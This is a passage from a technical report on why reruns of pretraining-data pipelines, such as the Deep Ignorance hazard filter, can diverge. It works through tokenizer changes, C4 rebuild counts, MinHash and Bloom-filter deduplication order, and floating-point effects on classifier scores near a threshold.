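The filter's decisions also depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Suppose the developer stored the flagged token positions, and a new tokenizer version splits one early word into two tokens instead of one. Every later position is then off by one, and the rerun removes the wrong tokens for the rest of the document.

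Rathi and Radford made a planned change of tokenizer. They used Google's Gemma 2 model to label examples for training their classifier, then had to transfer the labels to the different tokenizer used by the models they trained. If a flagged Gemma token covered only part of a new token, they flagged the whole new token. For example, Gemma might split "coronavirus" into "corona" and "virus", with only "virus" flagged. If the other tokenizer treats the word as a single token, the whole word is flagged. Converting the labels back would flag both parts, so the original labels can't be recovered from the converted ones. An auditor needs the original labels and the conversion rule.

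Chunk boundaries also matter more here. Rathi and Radford built their classifier on models with a context of 1,024 tokens, an eighth of ModernBERT's limit, so even an average-length web page may not fit in one chunk. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, for example to tell a biological virus from a computer virus, and a badly placed boundary removes some of those words.

These token mismatches could affect the trained model. When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering significantly less effective, though random flips are a harsher test than a few shifted boundaries.

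### What two rebuilds show

C4 gives a rough idea of how much two copies of a whole corpus can differ. Hugging Face hosts a copy prepared by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and the dataset catalog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, gives separate counts for C4. Both sources cover the main English version and a smaller one limited to news sites, called RealNews-like.

| Part of C4 | Allen Institute copy | TensorFlow catalog | Difference |
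|---|---|---|---|
| Main English, training | 364,868,892 | 364,613,570 | 255,322 (0.07%) |
| Main English, validation | 364,608 | 364,724 | 116 (0.03%) |
| RealNews-like, training | 13,799,838 | 13,804,817 | 4,979 (0.04%) |
| RealNews-like, validation | 13,863 | 13,855 | 8 (0.06%) |

These gaps are small, but they are only lower limits on the real differences. Each copy could have a million documents that the other lacks, and the counts would still be equal. The same document could also have different text in each copy.

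Neither publisher explains the gaps. The Allen Institute's copy is larger for the main training set but smaller for the news set, so lost input files alone probably don't explain both gaps. Comparing the number of pages in each copy before cleaning would help, but the dataset card has a question mark in place of the Allen Institute's figure.

A difference in software version is one plausible cause. TensorFlow's catalog lists five versions of C4, from 2.2.0 to 3.1.0, all marked "No release notes". The older build code on Hugging Face does have a note for version 2.3.0, which began removing repeated lines within a page. That change altered the text and could also have altered the number of documents, because the code discards pages that have too few sentences left. The dataset card doesn't give the version behind the Allen Institute's copy.

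The bad-word list is another possible cause, since the code downloads it again for each build. The Allen Institute also published a version of C4 without this filter, and that version has 28.5 million more training documents. An edit to the list that changed the number of removals by less than 1% would be enough to produce the gap of 255,322. The news version also depends on a downloaded list of news sites, and its code uses a library called tldextract to separate a site's name from endings such as ".co.uk". The public list of those endings changes over time.

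Duplicate addresses could also change a rerun's output. C4's code ignores "www" when it compares addresses, so it would treat two captures like those in Common Crawl's worked example as one page. The capture it keeps depends on the order in which they arrive. If one has a few more sentences than the other, this can affect whether the page passes the later checks.

In older releases of Hugging Face's datasets library, the C4 script built the corpus from Common Crawl files. Release 1.9.0 replaced that script with one that downloads the Allen Institute's finished copy. A researcher who recorded only the dataset's name could therefore get either a new build or the finished copy, depending on the library version.

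The RedPajama project had a harder task in 2023, when it tried to recreate the training data of Meta's LLaMA model. Meta had described its sources and processing steps in a paper but had not released the data or all the settings. The RedPajama team had to choose Common Crawl snapshots, train its own classifier for page quality and pick a threshold for it. It tuned its quality filters so that the amount of text roughly matched Meta's figures, so, as with OpenWebText, the similar totals are not evidence that the documents are the same. Likewise, an auditor who adjusts a hazard filter's threshold until it removes the published percentage can no longer use that percentage as a check.

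### Freezing the software

A developer can prevent much of this drift by preserving the software along with the data. A lock file lists the exact version of every library in the pipeline, including those that other libraries depend on, and often a hash of each, but someone else must still keep those versions available. A container image avoids this problem by storing the libraries themselves in one file with most of the operating system. The developer should keep the image itself, because rebuilding it from its instructions a year later may pull in newer components. The developer should also archive the binaries of any programs compiled from source, since a newer compiler can produce a program that behaves slightly differently.

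With such an image, the auditor can use the same releases of trafilatura, langdetect and the tokenizer as the original run. These tools mostly process text on CPUs, so they should give the same output on most machines.

An image of the software doesn't include files that the pipeline downloads while it runs. A preserved copy of C4's build code would still fetch today's bad-word list, so the developer has to save such files and point the code to the saved copies. Even the same version of langdetect can give different results on the same text if nobody set the seed. The image may also lack settings that an engineer typed on the command line or that the program took from the machine's environment.

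A container can't include the processor, and it normally uses the host machine's operating system kernel and graphics driver. The classifier can therefore produce slightly different scores on another machine even when the container is identical. An old image also may not support new graphics processors. The auditor then has to find old hardware or update the numerical libraries that the container was meant to keep fixed.

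Before a full rerun, an auditor can test the environment on a few thousand pages and compare the results with records from the original run. For this to work, the developer must have saved each page's extracted text, detected language, matched blocklist terms, token numbers and chunk boundaries during that run. A sample that included Greek letters, unusual hyphens, tables, computer code and very long documents would expose most of the problems described here within minutes.

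## Deduplication and other steps that depend on random seeds or processing order

Two runs with identical software can produce different corpora if a step uses random numbers or depends on the order in which documents arrive. Deduplication, which removes repeated text, can do both. Web crawls contain many copies because news sites reprint agency stories and crawlers fetch the same pages month after month. According to *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing duplicate documents cut the web corpus FineWeb-Edu from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion.

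An auditor of Deep Ignorance can skip deduplication because O'Brien and colleagues started from deduplicated data. In a rerun from raw pages, the hazard filter gets whichever copies deduplication happened to keep.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Exact copies are easy to find because they have the same hash. Near-copies, such as an article with a new date in the footer, need a looser test, usually MinHash.

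The program first breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of words, characters or tokens. With five-word sequences, "the virus spread quickly through the town" contains three. If another document has "city" in place of "town", the two documents have four distinct sequences in total and share two of them. Their Jaccard similarity s is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

Next, a hash function turns every sequence into a number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Each of the four distinct sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two documents get the same minimum only if they share that sequence, so the chance of a match equals s. One match is weak evidence, so the program repeats this with many hash functions, which it generates from a random seed. The list of minimums is the document's signature.

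Comparing every pair of signatures would take too long. The program therefore cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers, and two documents become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, used 14 bands of 8 for Arabic, Turkish and Hindi text, the same setting as in *FineWeb2* (2025) and in the Turkish pipeline of Yılmaz and colleagues. A given band matches with probability sʳ, so the chance P of catching the pair is:

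P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

Finally, the program joins matched pairs into clusters and keeps one document from each.

Two runs with the same seed and text catch the same pairs. If the seeds are independent, the runs disagree about a pair with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is the probability that a single run catches it. The table shows this probability for 14 bands of 8, along with the effect of a later check that accepts only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8.

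| True similarity | Chance P of catching the pair | Runs disagree, no later check | Runs disagree, check on true similarity | Runs disagree, check on estimated similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 49% | 0% | about 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 14% | 14% | about 50% |
| 0.9 | above 0.999 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | about 0.2% |

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a check on true similarity. With this check, both runs reject every pair below the threshold, but a run can't recover a pair that its bands missed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a check by edit distance, which doesn't depend on the seed either. Alrashed and Orabona estimate similarity as the share of the signature's 112 numbers that match. This takes less compute, but the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04 near the threshold, so a pair with a true similarity of 0.8 is about as likely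 to pass as to fail.

The number of bands also matters. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, uses 8 bands of 8 hashes each. One run would detect a pair with a similarity of 0.8 with a probability of only 77%, and two runs with independent seeds would differ on that pair 35% of the time. But the paper gives the seed, 1337, so an auditor can use the same one. Deduplication also removed only 418 of the 298,102 documents, so a different seed would probably have changed little.

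These rates are per pair, so the effect on a whole corpus depends on how many pairs have moderate similarity. Some evidence suggests that few do. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM, reports that a new MinHash pass over RefinedWeb, a corpus already deduplicated with MinHash, found essentially nothing more to remove. The pass should have caught a good share of any remaining pairs with a similarity of 0.7. But RefinedWeb's makers had also cut out repeated passages, which would make leftover pairs less similar.

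### Which copy survives

A fixed seed determines which documents match but not which copy the program keeps. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of European Portuguese web pages, reports that Datatrove, a popular data-processing library, chooses the copy at random by default. In *Olmo 3*, the program keeps an arbitrary copy when the texts are identical and the most recently crawled one when they are only similar. The *Wieszcz-XIX* pipeline keeps the longest copy. The Beam pipeline ranks copies by source and quality and breaks ties by fixed rules.

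If two copies have the same crawl date or length and there is no rule for ties, which copy is kept may depend on which one the program read first. The reading order can change between runs because a storage system may list files differently or machines working in parallel may finish in a different order. A quality ranking can also change if the score comes from a model and shifts slightly between machines.

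Among duplicates, Alrashed and Orabona keep the document that comes first in a processing order they fixed to make runs reproducible. The rule still works if some files are missing, because the remaining documents stay in the same relative order. It fails if the auditor loads the source datasets in a different order.

Search engines have a similar problem with tied scores. Lin and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Score Ties on Repeatability in Document Ranking*, studied Lucene, an open-source search engine that breaks ties by an internal document number. Lucene's users often build an index with several threads, so the same document can get a different number each time the index is rebuilt. Lin and Yang built five indexes for each of seven collections and ran the same queries on all five. Average search quality usually differed only in the fourth decimal place, even though tied documents could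 appear in a different order.

They point out that such small differences make software hard to test, because a generous tolerance hides real bugs and a strict one causes false alarms. An auditor has the same difficulty with swapped duplicates, which barely affect the totals but change the list of documents.

### Bloom filters, shards and monthly batches

DCLM was deduplicated with a Bloom filter, a large array of bits that records which short sequences of text have already appeared. The program takes documents in turn, removes text made up mostly of sequences it has already recorded, and adds the new sequences to the array. It records a sequence by hashing it to several positions in the array and setting those bits to 1, and it counts a sequence as already recorded if all of its bits are 1. This check never misses a recorded sequence, but it sometimes gives a false positive because other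 sequences have set the same bits. *DataComp-LM* gives a false-positive rate of 0.01.

The program therefore keeps the first copy it processes, and the order can also change how many documents it keeps. Suppose a long report quotes a short hospital notice in full. If the notice comes first, the program keeps both because most of the report is new. If the report comes first, the program removes the notice because all of its sequences have already appeared. MinHash would normally keep both in either order, because the notice makes up only a small part of the report.

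The Allen Institute's tool for this method, *The big friendly filter*, runs each input file in its own thread, and all the threads share one Bloom filter. If two copies of an article are in different files, the surviving copy depends on which thread gets to its copy first, and this can vary between runs even on the same machine. Both copies might survive if the threads check them at the same moment. DCLM used a modified version of the method, so an auditor would need DCLM's code to know how it handled files.

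False positives can change too. The tool sets up its Bloom filter using the user's advance estimate of the number of sequences, so a different estimate can produce different false positives. Random hash functions have the same effect. fastbloom, a Bloom filter library for Rust, seeds its hash function randomly by default. The Allen Institute's tool saves the finished Bloom filter, but an auditor can't rerun deduplication with it, because it already contains the text of every document the run kept and would mark each one as a duplicate.

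*LSHBloom* (2024) combines the two methods by storing MinHash bands in Bloom filters, which saves memory. The program can then detect that a band has appeared before, but not in which document, so it can't compare the copies and choose the longest or newest.

Developers often split a large corpus into shards and deduplicate each one separately, which can leave many duplicates behind. *DataComp-LM* describes an imitation of RefinedWeb's method in 16 shards, where a MinHash pass over the combined result would have removed another 45% of the documents. According to Zyphra, DCLM's makers used ten shards, and the result still contained one cluster of nearly a million documents. If a program assigns documents to ten shards at random, two identical copies have a one-in-ten chance of ending up in the same shard. Two runs with independent assignments would then have an 18% chance (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) of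 disagreeing about whether to remove one of the copies. Independent MinHash seeds would cause no disagreement about identical copies.

Yılmaz and colleagues deduplicate one month of pages at a time, first against each other and then against the corpus accumulated so far. Suppose page B is similar to both A and C, but A and C aren't similar enough to match each other. If A arrives in January, B in February and C in March, the pipeline keeps A and C, but if an auditor starts with February, it keeps only B.

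### How a changed link can alter a hazard decision

MinHash clusters grow by chains of matches. *The Nordic Pile* (2023) explains that two groups of duplicates with one document in common become a single group, from which the program keeps only one document. A single match can therefore join two large groups, and a rerun that misses that match will leave them separate. *K2-V2* reports that documents in smaller clusters tend to share more bands, so large clusters may be more likely to split this way.

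Suppose an article about virus research exists in four versions. A is a news agency's original, and B is a newspaper's slightly longer version. C and D come from a blog that added a section on laboratory methods, and C is the longest of the four. In the original run, B and C agree in a single band, which joins all four into one cluster. In a rerun with a new seed, no band connects A and B to C and D. The scores below are invented, but the threshold of 0.0105 comes from Deep Ignorance.

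| Run | Copy the program keeps | Survivors and their scores | Left after the hazard filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one cluster | longest | C (0.013) | nothing |
| Rerun, two clusters | longest | B (0.009), C (0.013) | B |
| Original, one cluster | first in file order | A (0.006) | A |
| Rerun, two clusters | first in file order | A (0.006), C (0.013) | A |

If the program keeps the longest copy, the missed link leaves the rerun's corpus with an article that the original corpus lacks. The hazard filter reversed no decision, because it removed C both times and received B only in the rerun. An auditor who compared only the inputs shared by both runs would find perfect agreement, so the comparison has to allow for swapped duplicates. If the program keeps the first copy, both runs happen to end with A.

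A swap can also matter when the clusters stay the same. If a rerun keeps A instead of C, it loses the extra section, which may contain the blocklist terms that would have sent the article to the classifier.

*FineWeb2* and *Fine PT-PT Web* describe pipelines that use the size of a duplicate cluster to decide how often to repeat the document kept from it in training, so splitting a cluster also changes how often its text appears. Other pipelines cut repeated passages out of documents. If such a pipeline leaves one occurrence of a hazardous passage, the processing order may determine which document still contains it, and therefore which document the hazard filter removes.

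### Filtering before or after deduplication

According to *FineWeb2*, developers usually deduplicate last because it takes so much computation. *FineWeb2* deduplicated first so that many filters could be tested without later deduplication changing the results. A developer testing several hazard filters would have the same reason to deduplicate first.

Deduplicating first also reduces the compute needed for hazard filtering. The two-stage filter in Deep Ignorance took 2,880 processor-hours on data that was already deduplicated. If the data had been 6.2 times larger before deduplication, as with FineWeb-Edu, filtering it first would have taken about 17,900 processor-hours at the same rate, more than the 15,600 used to train one model.

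The drawback is that the hazard decision then depends on which copy survived. If the filter runs first, it scores every copy, and an article disappears only if the filter removes all of them. In the example above, it would remove C and D, and deduplication would then keep either A or B. Both runs would keep some version of the article, so the result would be more repeatable, but the filter would be weaker. If the filter's decision on a document changed between runs, that could still affect deduplication, because removing a document that links two groups can split the cluster.

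A stricter option is to score every copy and remove the whole cluster if any copy exceeds the threshold. The choice of survivor would no longer matter, but the developer would have to pay to score all the copies. The result would still depend on which documents were linked as duplicates, and a mistaken link could make the filter remove a harmless document.

### Shuffling, sampling and replacement documents

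Pipelines usually shuffle documents before training. This doesn't affect hazard decisions, but it can affect which documents the model is trained on if the developer stops at a fixed number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the data, to match the 550 billion tokens of the unfiltered model. If the web documents that the blocklist removed were of average length, replacing them took about 42 billion tokens of repeated web text. An auditor would need the shuffled order to know which documents were repeated.

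The replacement step in the main-text weak filter is harder to reproduce. It needed about 4.4 million escalated documents that the classifier had approved, but O'Brien and colleagues describe the step without giving the source of these replacements, the sampling method or a seed. The annealing data couldn't have supplied them all without repeats, because it had only about 3.9 million approved documents and they were already in the set.

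The replacements more likely came from the web documents, because the weak filter had left all 34.5 million escalated ones out of pretraining. The classifier approved 47% of the escalated documents in the annealing data, and at the same rate, about 16 million of the web documents would be available as replacements. Two independent random samples of n documents from a pool of N share n²/N documents on average, which is about 1.2 million here. The other 3.2 million replacements, about 3.6% of the annealing set, would differ even if both runs agreed on every classifier decision.

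Recording the seed may not be enough if the pool changes. If the program chooses random positions in a list and a flipped decision adds one document near the top, every later position holds a different document. It is more stable to hash each document's identifier together with the seed and take the documents with the lowest hashes. An extra document in the pool can then displace at most one replacement.

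### What repeatable choices cost

Most of the remedies take little work if the developer plans for them. The developer should give each document a permanent identifier before processing starts, such as its archive file name and starting byte. A hash of the extracted text is less suitable because it changes with the extraction software. After applying any preference for length, date or quality, the program can break ties between duplicates by keeping the one with the lowest identifier.

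When Lin and Yang did this for search results, simple queries on their web collections took about 20% longer. The worst case was a two-stage search of tweets, which took 90% longer. Deduplication should slow down much less because the program breaks ties once per cluster, while a search engine does so for every query.

The developer has to record each seed and preserve the software that uses it, because a different random-number generator can turn the same seed into different hash functions. Some seeds are easy to overlook. For example, Python changes its built-in hash for text every time it starts unless the user fixes the seed.

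Bloom filters are harder to make repeatable. The program would have to process documents in a fixed order, but the Allen Institute's tool gets much of its speed from handling many files at once. A developer who wants to keep that speed can log which documents the tool removed. At one bit per document, the log for a corpus the size of the Deep Ignorance web data would take about 51 megabytes.

With MinHash, the developer can store a full list of the documents in each cluster. At 8 bytes each for the document and cluster identifiers, the list would take about 6.6 gigabytes for 410 million documents and about 1.6 terabytes for the 97 billion documents that Reflection had after exact deduplication. *FineWeb2* recorded only the size of each cluster, which isn't enough to identify its members. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* can keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster.

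PUFFER, a deduplication system that Zyphra described in 2026, permanently keeps its MinHash index and a record of where each document came from. It can also resume an interrupted job without changing the result. The developer has to maintain the index for years, but can delete a document from it on request. Documents can't be deleted from an ordinary Bloom filter, because other documents may depend on the same bits.

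If the original run's cluster list and a record of which copies it kept are available, an auditor can run the hazard filter on those same copies and check deduplication separately. The auditor can check the list by calculating the true similarity of linked documents in a sample of clusters. This would reveal false links, but finding duplicates that the original run missed would require a new search of the corpus.

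## Why the same classifier can score a document differently

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which a program adds the numbers. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ is exactly 0.1, but a computer that first adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ has no digits left for the 0.1, so it gets 0 after subtracting 10²⁰. If it subtracts one large number from the other first, it gets 0.1. Horace He gives this example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article published by the AI company Thinking Machines. In another example from the article, a program shuffles eight numbers 10,000 times and adds them up each time. The exact total is zero, but the program gets 102 different results, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

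A classifier performs a great many such sums. ModernBERT-Large, the model behind the Deep Ignorance classifier, has 395 million parameters, according to its developers' announcement, *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (2024). The classifier multiplies these learned numbers by a numerical representation of the text and adds up the products, layer by layer. A rounding difference in an early layer affects all the later ones, and may change the seventh digit of the final score or the second, depending mostly on the number format.

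### Repeating a batch and changing its size

Graphics processors (GPUs) work fastest when they process many documents at once, in a batch. They divide the work among many cores, and people often blame differences between runs on the cores finishing in an unpredictable order. That order can affect the result if several cores add to one shared total as they finish. The same program can then give different results for identical input, which is called run-to-run nondeterminism.

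But running a language model on text rarely requires a shared total of this kind. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical, bit for bit. An auditor who reruns the same batch on the same hardware and software should therefore get the same scores.

A different batch size can change the scores, because the program may divide the additions differently. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and part of a document's score is the sum 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4. In a large batch there are enough documents to keep every core busy, so one core adds all four numbers in turn. It rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. In a small batch some cores would otherwise be idle, so the program splits the sum between two of them. The first core adds 1,000 + 4 and gets 1,000 again, but the second adds 4 + 4 and gets 8. The total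 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Repeating the run with the same batch size gives the same answer, but the two batch sizes give different answers, and neither is the exact total of 1,012.

A program is batch-invariant if the number of documents it processes at once doesn't affect any document's score. The usual GPU routines aren't batch-invariant because they split the work in whichever way is fastest for the batch. Batch-invariant routines exist, but they can be slower. In a test by Thinking Machines, multiplying one row of a matrix on its own and as part of a batch of 2,048 rows gave results that differed by up to 1,669. That is an extreme case, in which positive and negative products as large as a million nearly cancel out.

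The batch size can easily change in a rerun. The auditor's GPUs may have less memory than the developer's and need smaller batches. Even with the same batch size setting, the last batch on each processor is usually partly full, so dividing the work among 40 processors instead of 80 puts some documents in a batch of a different size.

Some classifiers' scores vary from run to run. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, calculated the same sum of 1,000 products 1,000 times on an Nvidia H100. Even with 64-bit numbers, the results varied by up to 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction. This was enough to change the classification of inputs almost exactly on the decision boundary, sometimes only once in a thousand identical runs. The order of addition also varied with the GPU model and with other jobs running on the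 same GPU. The researchers studied a simple linear classifier and graph neural networks, which often use shared totals to combine information from neighbouring points. ModernBERT shouldn't normally need shared totals, but an auditor can check for variation by scoring a few batches twice and seeing whether the scores match bit for bit.

### Number formats, quantization and padding

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured how such settings affect text classifiers. They trained 180 classifiers, using four designs based on the language models BERT and GPT-2, in three sizes, on five datasets, with three random seeds. The classifiers identified the sentiment of film reviews, the topic of news stories or the emotion in short messages. They then changed one setting at a time while keeping the model and the text fixed, and excluded 22 classifiers that did little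 better than guessing. Repeating a run with identical settings gave bit-for-bit identical results on every configuration they checked.

The number format had a much larger effect than the type of processor. The usual format, fp32, uses 32 bits for each number. The 16-bit formats fp16 and bf16 are faster and need half the memory. bf16 rounds more coarsely than fp16 because it uses more of its bits to cover a wide range of sizes. Switching from fp32 to bf16 changed the BERT classifier's raw outputs by up to 0.028 but didn't change any of its 192 predictions. Switching to fp16 changed the raw outputs by up to 0.0031. Moving BERT from an Nvidia GPU to an AMD processor, with fp32 on both, changed its outputs by no more than 0.000003.

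An auditor who uses a different GPU model from the developer's may still get different scores. Thinking Machines warns that the GPU and the version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can both affect results. Recording the precision as "fp32" may also be incomplete, because Kasa and colleagues found that one library carried out fp32 multiplications at reduced precision for speed.

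Quantization, a more drastic way to save time and memory, uses a scale factor to convert numbers to small integers, often of 8 bits. If the program calculates the scale from the whole batch, one document with unusually large values changes the rounding for all the others. A rerun can then change a document's score by grouping it with different documents. In batches of 256, swapping the other documents changed 14 of 384 predictions (3.65%) for a GPT-2 classifier, but BERT's predictions hardly changed. Fixing the scale in advance prevents the other documents from affecting the rounding. With ordinary fp32 or bf16, the content of the other documents had no effect.

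Kasa and colleagues found that a document's position in the batch changed BERT's raw outputs by only about 10⁻⁶ on a GPU, though Thinking Machines reports that position makes no difference in most libraries. A missing document can shift all the later ones by one place, so an auditor shouldn't expect outputs to match bit for bit even at the same batch size.

The largest effect in the study came from padding. All texts in a batch must have the same length, so the program adds filler tokens to the shorter ones. For the GPT-2 classifiers, it added them on the left, which moved the real text to later positions. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, so the model received a different input for the same text. Changing the amount of padding changed 35,591 of 176,778 predictions, or 20.1%.

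BERT, with the padding on the right, had no changes in the same number of comparisons. Kasa and colleagues also tested a fine-tuned ModernBERT, which also pads on the right but encodes the distance between words instead of fixed positions. None of its 29,463 predictions changed. This is encouraging for a rerun of Deep Ignorance, but the test used the smaller base version of ModernBERT and varied only the padding. It doesn't show how much the model's scores would change with a different batch size under bf16.

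### How often predictions changed

When Kasa and colleagues changed only the batch size or shape in fp32, no prediction flipped in 226,104 comparisons, and no probability moved by as much as 0.00001. In bf16, the same kind of change moved one probability by 56.7 percentage points. Predictions flipped mostly where the two leading classes were nearly tied. When the raw outputs for those two classes differed by at most 0.01, 30.6% of predictions flipped, compared with 0.18% when they differed by at least 0.25.

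The 56.7-point shift didn't change the predicted class. But a hazard filter with a threshold of 0.0105 would remove a document whose score shifted from 0.005 to 0.02, even though the classifier rates it as probably harmless both times.

In one comparison that is closer to a filter's decision, Kasa and colleagues set score thresholds using the original outputs and counted how many decisions changed when they altered the settings. Cutting the batch size from 32 to 8 changed 0.0004% of 799,620 decisions, or about three. Switching from fp32 to bf16 changed 3.077%.

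In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes classified film reviews as positive or not and text messages as spam or not. Khatri ran the models at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in three number formats and compared each probe's classifications of the same text across these settings.

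Across all the comparisons, 0.076% of verdicts on fixed text changed. If only the batch size differed, the rate was 0.143% in bf16 and 0.018% in fp16. In fp32, none of 201,960 verdicts changed, including those on text that the models had generated. (In the other formats, the generated text itself could come out differently, and verdicts on it changed far more often.)

The probes' overall accuracy changed only about half as much as the share of changed verdicts, because some changes corrected mistakes while others introduced them. An auditor who compares only the percentage of documents removed would similarly miss verdict changes that offset each other.

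These tasks are very different from hazard filtering. The texts were short, with a 512-token limit in most of Kasa and colleagues' tests, while ModernBERT can process chunks of 8,192 tokens. In one of their bf16 tests, lengthening reviews from 32 to 256 tokens raised the largest change in a raw output from 0.41 to 1.53. That classifier summed a score for every token, so a ModernBERT classifier may be less sensitive to length. Score changes also grew with model size, and the largest models they tested had 12 layers.

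Most of their examples were also easy to classify. The blocklist in a hazard filter passes on documents that contain suspicious terms. Many of these documents are ordinary biology papers or news articles, so more of them may score near the threshold. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than the ones in the study because safety probes work on harder material and must raise few false alarms. However, BERT was the most stable of Kasa and colleagues' main designs, and it is the closest relative of ModernBERT among them. The 3.077% includes the less stable GPT-2 classifiers, so it may be far too high for ModernBERT.

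### Estimating flips near a threshold

An auditor can estimate how many documents will flip to the other side of the threshold without rerunning the whole corpus. With a threshold of 0.0105, if every score rises by 0.0002 in the rerun, only documents that originally scored between 0.0103 and 0.0105 will flip. If each 0.001-wide range of scores near the threshold contains 1% of documents, that is about 0.2% of all documents. If the scores fell instead, documents just above the threshold would flip.

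In a real rerun, different scores move by different amounts and in both directions. For a change of size |δ|, the share of documents close enough to flip is roughly |δ| times the density of scores at the threshold. Averaging over all the changes gives:

flip rate ≈ f(t) × mean |δ|

Here t is the threshold, f(t) is the share of documents per unit of score at t, and the mean is taken over documents scoring near t. The approximation works if f is fairly even over the distance that scores move. It fails if scores cluster on a few values, as they may in bf16, or if they change enough for documents far from t to cross it.

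The classifier's raw output is easier to work with than the probability. For a classifier with a single output, the raw output is the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and a probability of 0.0105 has a logit of about −4.55.

The published percentages for Deep Ignorance give a rough estimate of how densely documents score near the threshold. The filter removed 4.96% of the annealing documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at 0.5, so 2.94% scored between the two. Since the blocklist escalated 9.36%, about 31% of escalated documents lie in that range. If they are spread evenly over its 4.55 logit units, each unit contains about 6.9% of escalated documents. If every logit moved by 0.028, the most that BERT's outputs moved between fp32 and bf16, about 0.2% of escalated documents (0.069 × 0.028) would cross the threshold.

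Several parts of this estimate are uncertain. The 6.9% is an average over a wide range, and the density at 0.0105 may well be higher if many harmless documents score just below it. Using BERT's largest change as the mean overstates the effect for BERT, but ModernBERT is much larger and its outputs may change more. If the classifier has separate outputs for "hazardous" and "harmless", the logit is the difference between them and can change by up to twice as much as either one. With the original run's scores, an auditor could count the documents near the threshold and measure the changes on a small sample.

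### The threshold of 0.0105 in bf16

O'Brien and colleagues report that they trained the classifier entirely in fp32, but their description of the filter doesn't give the number format or batch size they used to score the documents. Models trained in fp32 are commonly run in bf16 to save time. The length of their filtering run doesn't show which format they used, because it works out to about 7 trillion operations per second for each H100, a rate either format could reach. The released code may include these settings.

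The format matters because bf16 can represent only a few values near the threshold. The table shows the gap between adjacent representable logits around −4.55 and the resulting gap in probability.

| Format | Step in the logit | Step in the probability |
|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.0000005 | 0.000000005 |
| fp16 | 0.0039 | 0.00004 |
| bf16 | 0.031 | 0.0003 |

In bf16, the closest possible logits on either side of the threshold are −4.5625 and −4.53125, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.01033 and 0.01065. The filter keeps a document with the first value and removes one with the second, so a difference of one bf16 step can change the decision.

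The threshold happens to lie almost exactly halfway between these two logits, so rounding an otherwise exact logit to the nearest step would put nearly every document on the correct side. Most of the flips would come from rounding in earlier layers, which can move the logit before the final rounding. A classifier with two outputs could have finer steps, depending on the size of each output.

Rounding can also produce ties. Suppose the program calculates the logit accurately but stores the probability in bf16. The bf16 value nearest to 0.0105 is about 0.010498, and every score within 0.00003 of that value rounds to it. If the program converts the threshold to bf16 too, all these documents score exactly at the threshold. The filter then keeps them all if its rule is to remove documents "above" the threshold, but removes them all if the rule is "at or above". At the rough density above, this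 affects about 0.04% of escalated documents. If the program compares the rounded scores with an unrounded 0.0105, the scores fall just below the threshold and the filter keeps the documents under either rule.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, the filter keeps documents that score below the threshold and removes those that score above it, which leaves open what happens to documents that score exactly at the threshold. This would hardly matter in fp32 because such ties are rare, but they are more common in bf16, so the auditor needs to know which comparison the code made and when it rounded the numbers.

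### Documents with several chunks

A long document's score is the highest of its chunk scores, so the formula needs the density of those highest scores. The document's score can't change by more than the largest change in any chunk's score. If one chunk scores 0.9 and the rest are near the threshold, small changes in the rest don't affect the decision.

A document that was originally kept is much more likely to be removed in a rerun if all its chunks score just below the threshold. Suppose it has ten such chunks, and each has a 5% chance of rising above the threshold. If the changes are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A document that was originally removed is less likely to be kept in a rerun if several of its chunks scored above the threshold. If three chunks are just above it and each independently has a 5% chance of falling below, the chance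 that all three do is 0.0125%.

Taking a document's highest chunk score as its overall score can make flips more common in one direction. If the original run used fp32 and the rerun uses bf16, the rerun's scores have more random error, and taking the highest score favours upward errors. The rerun would then remove slightly more long documents than the original. If both runs used bf16 with different batch sizes, the flips should roughly balance. Most web documents fit in a single chunk, so the imbalance would affect only a minority of them.

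### Scaling up to 34.5 million documents

In Deep Ignorance, the blocklist escalated about 34.5 million of the 410 million web documents. Even a very low flip rate could therefore affect many documents, and a small test could easily show no flips. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. For 226,104 trials with no flips, the limit is 0.0013%, which would be about 460 flips among 34.5 million documents.

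Kasa and colleagues reused the same classifiers and texts across trials, so the trials weren't independent and the true limit is higher by an unknown amount. They also counted changes in the most probable class rather than crossings of a threshold as low as 0.0105.

The table applies this limit and the other rates to the 34.5 million documents. The results illustrate scale and are not predictions for the Deep Ignorance classifier.

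| Source of the rate | Flip rate | Flips among 34.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, with BERT's largest change from GPU to CPU in fp32 | 0.00002% | 7 |
| Kasa and colleagues: threshold decisions, batch size cut from 32 to 8 | 0.0004% | 140 |
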